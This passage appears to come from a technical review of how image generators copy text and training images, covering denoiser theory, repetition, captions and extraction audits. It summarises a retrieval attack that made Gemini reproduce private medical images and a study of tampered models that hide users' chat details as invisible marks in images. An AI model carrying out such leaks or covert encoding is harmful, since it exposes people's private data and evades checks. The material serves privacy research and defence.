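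The rendered word depended on one of 24 attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and three of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL. These layers hold less than 1% of each model's weights. In DeepFloyd IF, the swap cut the rendered text's similarity to the original word from 0.55 to 0.26 and raised its similarity to the new word from 0.24 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares characters. The rest of the picture kept matching the original prompt even when the saved text described a different scene.

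Attention also shows where a string will appear. *FreeText* (2026) computes a map for a quoted string $s$ by averaging over its tokens:

$$M(x,y) = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{k \in T_s} A_{x,y,k}$$

Here $A_{x,y,k}$ is the weight that position $(x,y)$ in the picture gives to token $k$, and $T_s$ contains the string's tokens plus a few special tokens that attract high weights throughout. High values mark the area where the lettering will go. With an open model, an investigator could compute such a map for each phrase of a long expanded prompt and check whether any map has high values over the digits on the card. A clear match would suggest that the digits came from that phrase. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that they came from elsewhere, because the method was built for text that the prompt requests, not for memorised strings.

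In image-to-image generation, the program encodes a source picture, adds noise up to an intermediate level, and then removes the noise while following the prompt. A strength setting controls how much noise the program adds. With a strength of 0.6 and fifty steps, it runs only the last thirty. At 0 it returns the source, and at 1 it effectively ignores it (Bohacek and Farid, 2025, *GenAI Confessions*). The commercial generator Midjourney has a scale that runs the other way, from 0, which ignores the source, to 3, which returns it. A tester therefore needs to know which scale applies before interpreting a "low" setting.

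With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the mixing equation from the first section multiplies the source by about 0.87 and the noise by 0.50 at a strength of 0.2. At 0.6, it multiplies the source by 0.40 and the noise by 0.92. In Bohacek and Farid's examples, images the model had not trained on began to drift visibly from the source at a strength of about 0.6. Training images stayed closer, which is the basis of a membership test covered in a later section. Noise hides fine detail before large shapes, so at medium strengths the output can copy the layout of a scanned business card but invent the digits.

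Editing models usually receive the reference picture as extra tokens without added noise, so the network can draw on its fine detail at every step. This helps when a user wants the same mug on a new background, but it also makes plain copying easy. Zheng, Misraa and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation*, describe "copy-paste artifacts", in which the subject reappears in the same pose whatever scene the prompt describes. They attribute these to pipelines that encode the text and the reference separately, where the encoded reference preserves appearance well but contributes little to understanding the request. *MorphSIG* (2026) also identifies fine detail taken directly from the reference as a major cause.

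Zheng and colleagues withhold the encoded reference during the early steps, when the layout forms, and instead guide those steps with a language model that reads the prompt and the picture together. Both sources guide the middle steps, and the encoded reference alone guides the last ones. This gives the subject a new pose, but it may do little to keep a telephone number in the reference out of the output, since the last steps settle details such as small lettering.

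Some systems copy letter shapes on purpose. In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RepText*, the user types the text, and software draws it in the chosen font on a blank image. The system extracts the outlines of the letters, marks their position, and feeds both to an added network that steers FLUX, an open image generator. It also mixes the letter shapes into the starting noise. If $z$ is the encoded picture of the letters and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the starting point inside the text area is

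$$x_T = 0.9\,\epsilon + 0.1\,z$$

and pure noise everywhere else. Using $z$ on its own damaged the picture, because the network expects noise at the start.

Wang and colleagues do not put the text in the prompt. They compare the process to a child tracing letters in a copybook without being able to read them. Searching the prompt for the number would therefore find nothing, even though the number came from the user. They also report that the text sometimes looks stiffly pasted on, like a signature or a watermark, and that extra text, usually meaningless or repeated, can appear outside the chosen area. Text that looks like a copied watermark can therefore be the user's own words.

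### Unwanted copying as a privacy problem

Common tests have given developers some incentive to build models that copy too much. For pictures of people, many papers score how closely the generated face matches the reference photo. *AnyPhoto* (2026) points out that reproducing the reference maximises this score, even if the prompt asks for a new pose or expression. It therefore compares the generated face mainly with a real photograph of the scene that the prompt describes, and separately reports whether the result leans towards the reference. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) found that conventional scores for video generators also correlated strongly with copying, and that rankings could reverse when a model had to show its subject in ways the reference did not. However, models that generalised better made too little use of the reference even when copying was correct.

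Most of this work concerns faces and objects, but a model that copies fine detail from a reference image can also copy a name badge or an address on a parcel. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better preservation of the subjects in reference photos, which may also make accidental copying of lettering more accurate.

The clearest measurements concern retrieval systems, which look up records in a database and add them to the model's input. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) connected image-generating models to databases of private-style pictures. Each attack combined random text, to trigger retrieval, with an instruction to generate the same image as the retrieved one. In 500 attempts on a set of medical images, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 366 near-identical copies, covering 81 of the 101 different images retrieved. On handwritten notes it produced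 455, covering 69 of 75. A picture counted as a copy if its mean squared error was below 90, or about 0.04 on the distance scale introduced earlier, which is much stricter than the 0.15 used for Stable Diffusion.

These figures come from explicit requests for copying, so they do not measure how often it happens by accident. Replacing the instruction with a single full stop produced notably fewer copies. However, the figures do show that these systems did little to stop anyone from getting a stored private picture by asking for it.

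An image can leak information without containing readable text. In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) studied models that both chat and generate images. Unmodified models largely ignored earlier conversation unrelated to the picture. Models that an attacker had tampered with could encode details from that conversation, such as the user's finances or political beliefs, as invisible marks in later images. Anyone who obtained the images and knew the scheme could read the details, but a check for legible strings would miss them.

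None of these cases involves memorised training images, but the harm to the person can be just as serious. People share pictures more widely than chats, and if Willison had posted the dog picture without noticing the sign, he would have told strangers where he lives. The person exposed may not be the user, since a medical database holds other patients' scans. The usual remedies for memorisation do not help. Removing a photograph from the training set does not remove a copy from a database, and a test could correctly show that the model was not trained on the photograph while the system keeps reproducing it. The service has to control what reaches the generator, for instance by limiting what it retrieves or letting users exclude old chats.

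### Replacing the string

Testing a model on text it never saw in training helps separate copying from memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) test a deliberately extreme case. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat the text exactly. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training ended, which it could not have memorised. Repeating a passage that is in the prompt is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

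A string can also come from a prompt that contains only part of it. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for an odd-looking prompt, shorter than a target sentence, that makes a model output that sentence. On the language model Llama 2 13B, this worked for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt for Brunson's sentence included several of its words, such as "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Someone investigating a telephone number should therefore also look for fragments in the prompt, such as the last four digits or a number written out in words.

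Applied to images, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Recover the full input: the revised prompt, earlier messages, stored memories, search results and every picture in the conversation.
2. Remove the string and its fragments from all the text, and generate again with many seeds.
3. Replace any reference image with a blank one of the same size, and generate again.
4. Put a fresh random string of the same length and format where the original was, and count how often it appears correctly.

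How to start the check depends on the service. OpenAI returns the rewritten prompt to developers in a field called revised_prompt. App users may not have this access and may have to repeat the request with memory and search turned off. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes how to call the image model directly with a single prompt, outside a conversation. If the revised prompt produces the number there too, the old messages and search results aren't needed to explain it. In a conversation, setting the tool's action to "generate" stops it from editing an earlier picture.

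For image-to-image generation, raising the strength to 1 has much the same effect as using a blank reference. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Bohacek and Farid started from a picture that was not in the training data and used the caption of a memorised training image. At a strength of 1, the result was nearly identical to the memorised image, so it must have come from the model and the caption.

The random string needs the same format as the original because some strings are easier to generate than others. A random telephone number should keep the original's area code and punctuation, and each test picture should have a different number, in case one is unusually easy. Ordinary text-recognition software should count the matches, because vision-language models can misread a near match as an exact one. Many random numbers will belong to real people, so the test cards should stay private.

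Suppose the tester finds that the revised prompt for the plumber's card contained the number. The tester edits that prompt and makes fifty cards with each version. The results below are invented.

| Number in the prompt | Cards showing that number correctly | Cards showing the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Fresh random number each time | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
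| None | not applicable | 0 of 50 |

The original number appeared correctly on 92% of cards and the random numbers on 90%. Because the samples were small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points. The generator copies whatever number is in the prompt, and the comparison provides no evidence of memorisation.

It gives little evidence against memorisation either. The model renders random numbers correctly so often that memorisation could barely improve its accuracy. Even if it had rendered the original number correctly on all fifty cards, the gap would have been weak evidence. If the two kinds of number were equally easy to render, all five mistakes would occur on the same kind of number about one time in 18.

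The run without a number is more informative, because the prompt no longer supplies the answer. None of the fifty cards matched, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, and the tester would need about 300 cards without a match to lower that limit to 1%. The rewriter is still the likely source, because the revised prompt contained the number and removing it from the prompt also removed it from the cards.

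Suppose instead that two of the fifty cards made with no number supplied still showed the original one. If a generator always got the area code right and invented the rest, the chance of even one match in fifty cards would be about 1 in 160,000. The tester should first check for an overlooked input, such as a search result, and for a placeholder number that appears on many templates. If neither explains the two cards, the most likely remaining source is a training image that showed that number, probably one the model saw many times.

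## Which training images a model is likely to store, and why

In the invented example of the plumber's business card, two of fifty cards still showed the original number when the input contained no number. If that number came from a training image, the tester needs to know which images a model is likely to copy. In theory, a perfectly trained model would copy its whole training set. Real models mostly don't, and the reasons also explain most of the cases where they do.

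### What perfect training would produce

For a finite training set, one can write down the estimate that would minimise the training loss. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, build their study on this formula. Suppose the training images are $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the network receives $z = x_i + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. (Dividing the mixing equation from the first section by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives this form.) The input does not include which image lies under the noise. The best estimate is therefore an average of all the training images, each weighted by the probability that it is the one underneath:

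$$D(z;\sigma) = \frac{\sum_i x_i \, e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose a training set contains two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.3. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the +1 image gets 92% of the weight and the estimate is 0.83. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the +1 image has about three million times the weight of the −1 image, and the estimate is 1.00. At $\sigma = 2$, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is 0.07, close to the average of the two images. Generation runs from strong noise to weak noise, so this ideal denoiser starts near the average of the training set and ends on one of its members. Gu and colleagues show that a network that matched the formula exactly could produce only training images.

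Suppose the training set contains a hundred copies of the +1 image and one copy of the −1 image. A noisy value of 0 is equally far from both images, so the estimate there would be 0 with one copy of each. With a hundred copies of +1, it is $(100-1)/101 = 0.98$. The extra copies matter most when the noise is strong. They move the noisy value at which the two images have equal weight from 0 to $-\sigma^2 \ln(100)/2$, which is −0.09 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and −2.3 at $\sigma = 1$. Sampling starts with strong noise, so almost every seed moves toward the repeated image early on.

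A caption reduces the number of training images that the ideal denoiser averages. If the prompt matches the captions of ten training images, the denoiser averages those ten. If it matches only one, the denoiser returns that image at every noise level, including the first step, so every seed gives the same picture.

### Size of the training set, length of training and size of the model

Real models come close to the ideal denoiser only when the training set is small. Majhi and Bagchi measured this in *The Null Is the Hard Part* by training a small, 3.9-million-weight model on different numbers of images from CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels). They generated 500 pictures from each trained model and counted a picture as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

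| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 pictures | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

A second run with 1,000 images gave six copies instead of two. The finding of no copies with 50,000 images is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison covered only 2,000 of the training images. If those were a fair sample, up to about 15% of the generated pictures could have been copies without the comparison detecting any. Gu and colleagues largely resolve this doubt. They trained a larger model on all 50,000 images, generated 10,000 pictures and also found no copies.

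However, their criterion can miss copies of repeated images, which are the ones most at risk of being memorised. It counts a picture as a copy only if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. If the training set contains two near-duplicates, a copy of one is about equally close to both. Much larger searches do find copies from CIFAR-10 models, as the next section describes.

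The table also mixes two causes, the size of the training set and how often the model sees each image. With a fixed number of steps, each image in a set of 100 comes up 500 times as often as each image in a set of 50,000. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and tracked image quality and copying during training. The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it took twice as long to begin when the set was twice as large.

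That delay could have arisen because each image in a larger set comes up less often. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the whole training set in every step, so that the model saw every image equally often. Copying still started later in proportion to the size of the set. They attribute this to neural networks learning smooth functions first, whereas the ideal denoiser for many images is very jagged at low noise. In the one-pixel example at $\sigma = 0.2$, the estimate jumps from −0.99 to +0.99 as the noisy value goes from −0.1 to 0.1. A network has to learn a great many such jumps to copy thousands of images, and until it does, it draws something in between that resembles no particular image.

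The exact step counts don't carry over to other systems. Bonnaire and colleagues used a simple training algorithm, and both stages arrived much sooner with Adam, which most developers use. The broad pattern probably does carry over, so continuing to train after the pictures stop improving would gain little and bring the model closer to copying.

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compared trained networks with the ideal denoiser on CIFAR-10 and found that intermediate noise levels were the most prone to memorisation. A network trained on 1,000 images reproduced training images even though, at low noise, it handled unseen images differently from the ideal denoiser, so a model can copy without matching it everywhere.

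Larger models copy more, but the number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how much a model copies. For each design, Gu and colleagues estimated the largest training set at which at least 90% of the model's output was copies. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised this limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Making it six times as deep left the limit between 1,000 and 2,000, although the deep network had 138 million weights. When two standard designs were trained on the same 1,000 images, one produced over 90% copies and the other about 45%.

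Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a model's width halved the training time before it began copying training images, but also halved the training time it needed to make good pictures. Over the range they tested, up to 16 million weights, a wider model was more likely to copy after the same number of training steps, but not if training stopped once each model made good pictures.

The widest network in Gu and colleagues' test had 219 million weights, or about 44,000 for each of the 5,000 images it mostly copied. Stable Diffusion has only five or six weights per training image. Based on size alone, it should copy nothing, so the images it does copy must differ from the rest in some way.

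### Repetition

A model most often stores an image because it is repeated in the training data. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, searched 8 million consecutive entries of LAION-2B, on which Stable Diffusion trained. They found about 50 groups of near-duplicates with at least 250 images each, around 45,000 images in all. Some groups consisted of similar bar charts, or of the placeholder a website shows when a picture is missing.

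Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced some of these groups, but only where the captions within the group were also alike, so repetition alone did not predict copying. To test this directly, Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images, and in some runs they made certain images five times as likely to come up. They scored each generated picture by its similarity to the nearest training image, using a copy-detection network called SSCD that gives identical pictures a score of 1. They reported the score that the top 5% of pictures reached.

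This score was 0.64 without repetition, 0.66 when the images were repeated with the same caption every time, and 0.58 when the captions varied. The rise to 0.66 is small enough to be noise. The difference between the two kinds of repetition is more convincing, because it appeared at every level tested and grew as repetition increased. Varied captions seem to split the training signal, so no single prompt leads strongly to the image.

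Repetition can also affect part of an image. In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) looked at about 1,000 LAION images whose captions mention an astronaut. A tenth showed the US flag, even when the caption mentioned neither the country nor a flag. They also generated 500 pictures for each of several astronaut prompts. The flag appeared in 24% of pictures of a child astronaut riding a dog and in 97.8% of pictures of an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit.

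Those percentages may be partly a result of the method, because Naseh and colleagues had first trained the model further on Midjourney images to improve picture quality, and those images may also have contained flags. Still, the original training images were all different, so a search for duplicate pictures would have missed the repeated flag.

Words can carry the same kind of association. "Van Gogh", "starry" and "night" occur together in thousands of LAION captions, most of them for copies of one painting. With the prompt "Van Gogh starry night", 64.6% of pictures passed the similarity threshold for the painting. With an absurd prompt about a starry night and a rubber wader that didn't mention the painter, 35.6% still did. Naseh and colleagues set each threshold by hand and measured similarity of content, so these figures include pictures that share the painting's style without copying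 it.

### Captions that single out an image

The theory of the ideal denoiser implies that a caption matching few images should cause copying even if it doesn't describe them. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with random labels. When they trained a model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same label, about 10% of its output was copies. Giving each image one of 1,000 random labels raised this to over 90%. Each label then covered about five images, so the model in effect had a thousand tiny training sets. In a model trained on all 50,000 images, assigning each one a unique label raised the share of copies from zero to more than 65%.

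Captions are more complicated than labels because a text encoder interprets them. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four kinds of caption. The model copied least when every image had the caption "An image" and most when each had its own automatically generated description. Captions of six random tokens led to less copying than the descriptions did, so the model apparently retrieves an image more readily from a caption that fits it. When they trained the text encoder as well, copying rose for every kind of caption, most clearly for the descriptions and the random tokens.

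Fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a general model to its own images, can combine a small dataset with specific captions. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten kinds of object. With 400 images captioned "a picture", 22% of the output was copies, and naming the object in the caption raised this to 47%. With 2,000 images, both figures fell below 0.3%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, produced no copies at its smallest setting. A print shop that fully fine-tunes a model on a few hundred of its customers' business cards would therefore be far more likely to reproduce one than a shop that uses the model unmodified.

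*The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) studied captions from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with doctors' reports, in which the hospital replaced each private detail with the same row of underscores. Dutt scored every caption by how much the noise prediction of RadEdit, an X-ray generator trained partly on these images, changed when it was given the caption instead of an empty prompt. In the top 1% of captions, which Dutt labelled memorised, the underscores contributed more to the score than any other token.

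Dutt suggests that the marker acts as a key because it is unlike ordinary words and common, occurring in 21,373 different captions. But a marker shared by so many captions cannot identify one X-ray, so much of the identifying information must come from the rest of the caption. His follow-up test is consistent with this. He generated 50 X-rays from the same caption and measured the distances between them, where smaller distances suggest memorisation. Replacing the marker with random words or numbers, or deleting it, raised the average distance only from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.45.

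The evidence that these captions trigger copies is also indirect. Dutt measured how strongly a caption steers the model and how alike its pictures are, but did not match them to training X-rays, and chest X-rays resemble one another anyway. Whether or not the captions trigger copies, replacing the telephone numbers in the captions of business cards with a marker before training would leave the numbers legible in the pictures.

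### Guidance and padding

Two newer explanations concern how a model reproduces a stored image. Kim and colleagues showed that guidance exaggerates a stored image at the first step. The one-pixel example shows how generation still ends at the stored image. Suppose the prompt matches only the image at +1, and the guidance scale is 7.5.

1. At the first step, the prediction with the prompt is already 1. The prediction without it is about 0, the average of the two images, so the combination is $7.5 \times 1 - 6.5 \times 0 = 7.5$, far beyond the image itself.
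2. This exaggerated value pulls the noisy picture towards +1. The network without the prompt receives the same noisy picture, so its estimate rises too. When it reaches 0.83, the combination is 2.1.
3. Once both predictions are 1, so is the combination, and the picture settles on the training image.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested 446 pairs of captions and training images that earlier work had linked, and 135 of the captions still produced at least one close copy in 20 attempts. For those 135, the prediction with the prompt was nearer the training image from the first step. The two predictions moved apart early in generation and then came together.

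In this account, guidance speeds up copying only of images the model has already stored. Given the caption alone, the ideal denoiser would reach +1 without guidance. All the models in the experiments used a guidance scale of 7.5, so the results do not show how much copying would remain at a lower scale.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) examines how the prompt reaches the image network. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, always outputs 77 embeddings (lists of numbers). The prompt's words fill some positions, followed by an end-of-text marker. CLIP's training directly adjusts only the end marker's embedding, which comes to summarise the whole sentence. If the prompt is shorter than 77 tokens, the software repeats the end marker to fill the remaining positions. A short prompt therefore gives the image network dozens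 of near-copies of one summary.

To measure the effect, Kim and No blanked out parts of the encoded text for 458 prompts known to trigger copies, then used SSCD to compare each new image with the one generated from the full text.

| What they blanked out | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
| The end marker only | 0.95 |
| The prompt's words | 0.42 |
| The padding | 0.07 |
| The end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

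The padding evidently carries most of the information that triggers a copy. This fits the finding that specific captions matter, because changing a word before encoding also changes the summary that the padding repeats. The padding's role in triggering copies does not show that it caused the model to store the image. Kim and No also point out that all known memorised prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, but most ordinary captions are short too.

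They go further and argue that the padding is the main reason Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost never makes exact copies. That version uses a different text encoder, which does not repeat the end marker. But its developers also removed duplicate images from the training data, and Somepalli and colleagues think this is why version 2.1 no longer copied the repeated groups. Because both changes came at once, comparing the two versions cannot show which mattered more. Training two otherwise identical models on the same data, one with each kind of padding, would isolate the effect of the padding.

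An explanation based on one encoder's padding may not apply to newer models with different encoders, but the effects of guidance and specific captions should carry over to any model that uses them.

### Typical images or outliers

Researchers also disagree about which images a model stores first when none is repeated. One view is that it stores outliers first, because an outlier has few similar images to average it away and adds more to the remaining training loss than an ordinary image does. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", which recovered Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, reports some support for this. Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training images least like the others, and each of the three occurred only once in its training set. The same approach found no reproductions in Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 outliers.

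Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings, built from smaller pieces by a fixed set of rules. Some rules came up more often than others, so some strings consisted mostly of common pieces, and the models reproduced those strings earliest in training. In a test on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, the models also reproduced faces with common combinations of features, such as hair and make-up, before unusual ones.

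The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The outlier test prompted Imagen with each image's own caption, which can make the model reproduce an image unlike any other. The test on strings and faces used no captions and counted an example as memorised when it first appeared among a large number of random outputs, so an outlier that the model had stored but rarely generated would be counted late. It is plausible that random sampling mostly produces typical images, while a specific prompt can also produce unusual ones. Testing this would require making both measurements on the same model.

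Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models copy pieces before wholes. Some overlap with the training data is inevitable, so they estimated the excess. If a fraction $f$ of all valid pieces occurs in the training set, and $N_c$ of $N_g$ valid generated pieces do, the share of copying beyond chance is

$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

For example, if the training set contains 10% of all valid pieces and 28% of the generated pieces occur in it, $\lambda$ is 0.2. In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose before any complete string appeared, and it rose first for common pieces. A search for whole copied images can therefore find nothing even though the model already repeats parts of its training data. Measuring $\lambda$ requires knowing all the valid pieces, which is possible for artificial strings but rarely for photographs.

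### Which images with text are at risk

Images that contain writing differ a good deal in how many of these conditions they meet. The last column below is a prediction from the evidence above, except for watermarks, logos, posters and product photographs, which researchers have seen models reproduce.

| Image | What repeats | Captions | What a model may reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with an agency's watermark | The mark, over different photographs | Varied | The mark, on new pictures |
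| Logo or film poster | The whole image | Usually name it | The whole image, including its lettering |
| Print-on-demand product photograph | Everything except the design | Nearly identical | The product and layout |
| Blank form or card template | Layout and specimen details | Similar | The layout, perhaps with the specimen number |
| Photograph of one real business card | Nothing | May name the firm | Usually nothing |

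Watermarks resemble the astronauts' flags. In the toy experiments with handwritten digits described earlier, each region of a picture depended mostly on itself. If large models behave even partly like that, the watermarked region is in effect one image repeated many times, even when the photographs differ.

Simple images, such as logos and forms, may also be at higher risk. In the model that Somepalli and colleagues trained on LAION images, generated pictures were more likely to resemble a training image closely if that image was simple, with a correlation of about −0.3 between complexity and similarity. But they also noticed that SSCD sometimes gives high similarity scores to unrelated pictures because both have plain textures, so part of the correlation may come from the measurement.

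A telephone number that occurs in one training image fails most of these conditions. Storing it would take little space, since ten random digits contain only about 33 bits, but it would barely reduce the training loss, because a number 150 by 15 pixels covers less than 1% of a 512 by 512 image. When the noise is weak, the digits are visible in the input, so the network doesn't need to remember them. Large models also go through their training sets only a few times. A number seen once is therefore unlikely to be reproduced, but it is possible, since the three unique images from Imagen show that a single appearance can be enough for a model to store a whole picture.

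Suppose the tester searches the web for the number on the plumber's card and finds it on a stock photograph of a business card, which about 400 print shops use in their listings under titles such as "plumber business card template". This invented case would meet the main conditions for storage, with one image repeated hundreds of times under similar captions. An ideal denoiser would draw that card as often as it occurs among the training images that match the prompt. If 10,000 images match and 400 are copies of the card, it would appear in 4% of the outputs, the same rate as the tester's two in fifty. The agreement is weak evidence, because two in fifty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and real models depart from the ideal. The listing titles are more useful to the tester because they are probably close to the captions the model was trained on, and a prompt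 that repeats them is the most likely to reproduce the photograph.

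## Extracting training images: methods and results

In the invented example of the plumber's business card, the tester suspects that the source is a stock photograph from print shops' listings, and the title of those listings is a promising prompt. The next step is to test whether the model will reproduce the photograph.

Researchers have been extracting training images from image generators since 2022. Their methods differ mainly in what they require: captions from the training data, a good guess at the wording of such captions, control over the sampling program, or part of the training image. Most published counts of extracted images are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both released in 2022, so they do not measure what current generators do.

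### Prompting with training captions

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each of 9,000 captions, drawn at random from part of the model's training data. They then searched for the training image most similar to each picture. About 170 pictures, or 1.9%, scored above 0.5 on the SSCD copy-detection scale. Many of these contained obvious copies, often of a single object or a background.

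None of the 9,000 generated pictures matched the image whose caption had prompted it. The copies reproduced other training images, apparently because certain phrases were tied to those images. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description, the same sofa appeared about 20% of the time.

The figure of 1.9% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users receive copies. The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed some sources. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced Edvard Munch's "The Scream", which was in the training data but outside the images searched. However, captions taken from the training data probably cause more copying than ordinary prompts do, and not every picture scoring above 0.5 is a copy.

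Training images that a generated picture matched with a similarity score above 0.5 were also repeated more often in the searched data, appearing 34.1 times on average compared with 11.6 times for a random image. The next large audit therefore started with the most repeated images.

### Agreement between seeds

Nasr and colleagues wanted a signal of copying that does not depend on having the original image to compare with. They used agreement between seeds, since a stored image tends to recur whatever the seed. Their audit of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had four steps:

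1. They used CLIP to turn each of the 160 million training images into a list of 512 numbers, and counted images with very similar lists as near-duplicates.
2. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total.
3. They compared the 500 pictures for each caption with one another, and flagged the caption if at least ten pictures were all nearly identical to each other.
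4. They ranked the flagged pictures by how closely they agreed, and checked them against the training images.

Whole-picture distance worked badly in the third step, because pictures with the same plain grey background counted as similar whatever else they showed. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles, 128 pixels on a side, and used the distance between the two least similar tiles:

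$$d(a,b) = \max_{k=1,\dots,16} \ell_2(a_k, b_k)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the $k$-th tiles of the two pictures. Two pictures now count as nearly identical only if they agree everywhere.

The audit found 94 training images that the model reproduced to within the distance of 0.15 described in the first section. Inspecting the top 1,000 pictures by eye raised the total to 109. The paper gives the increase as 13, which does not match its totals. The ranking produced 50 memorised images before the first false alarm. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person and 17% were products for sale. The logos and posters mentioned earlier amount to about 15 images.

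The yield of 109 images is small, about one caption in 3,200, even though the search concentrated on the captions most likely to work. But it is also a minimum, because the test can miss images that the model has stored. If a prompt produces a stored image with probability $p$ for each seed, the chance of at least ten copies among 500 pictures is over 99% when $p$ is 4%, about 54% when $p$ is 2%, and only about 3% when $p$ is 1%.

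A model can also copy several different training images in response to one prompt. If each output had a 1% chance of copying each of ten memorised photographs, about a tenth of the outputs would be copies, but the test would flag the prompt only about a quarter of the time.

Far fewer generated pictures are needed when the suspected original is available. *The Null Is the Hard Part* needed only two per original to confirm 36 of 61 known memorised images. It compared the generated pictures with the originals and calibrated the scores against control images.

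Nasr and colleagues ran the same test on Google's Imagen, a larger model, with its 1,000 most duplicated captions, and found 23 memorised images. They describe this rate, 2.3%, as much higher than Stable Diffusion's 0.03%. The comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion search covered 350 times as many captions, including less duplicated ones, for which memorised images should be rarer.

Their outlier tests, in which only Imagen reproduced any images, are more convincing. They chose the outliers by each training image's average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours. They attribute the difference between the two models to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset. Imagen's training data are private, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

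A search for copies can also fail because it is too small. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and generated about a million pictures without prompts. They counted a match only if a picture was unusually close to one training image compared with the next closest. They recovered 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the collection. Gu and colleagues generated fewer pictures and trained on more images, which helps to explain why they found no copies in their test.

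### Copies visible after one step

Generating 500 pictures per caption takes a lot of compute. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a signal of memorisation that takes much less. After a single denoising step, Stable Diffusion produced a blur for most captions but a recognisable picture for memorised ones. The ideal denoiser in the previous section would also produce a recognisable picture in one step for a caption that matches only one image.

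Webster turned this into two scores. The first requires access to the model's noise predictions and measures how much one step changes pure noise:

$$\text{DCS}(c) = \lVert \sigma_1\epsilon - D(\sigma_1\epsilon, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma_1$ is its strength at the first step, $c$ is the caption and $D$ is the denoised result. A high score suggests that the caption is memorised. Computing the score takes one run of the network per caption, so he could score the two million most duplicated captions and keep the 30,000 with the highest scores.

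The second score needs only the pictures, provided the user can set the number of steps to one. It finds the edges in four one-step pictures made with different seeds and counts the positions where the edges coincide. Blurry pictures have few edges, while copies have the same edges each time. This takes four runs of the network per caption, whereas Webster estimates that generating 500 full pictures would take at least 8,000. The edge score wrongly flagged some captions, such as those that produce textures or plain backgrounds, so he generated 500 pictures for the most suspicious captions and looked for repeats, as in the earlier audit.

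He also noticed sharp one-step pictures that did not match the image paired with their caption. Some were copies of a different training image. Others matched a training image except in one region, such as a furnished room where only the carpet changed. To detect these, he searched the training data for the closest image and masked out the part that varied.

The counts below are for different images. He obtained the counts for the other models using captions that had worked or scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1.

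| Model | Copies of the caption's own image | Copies of another training image | Copies except for one region |
|---|---|---|---|
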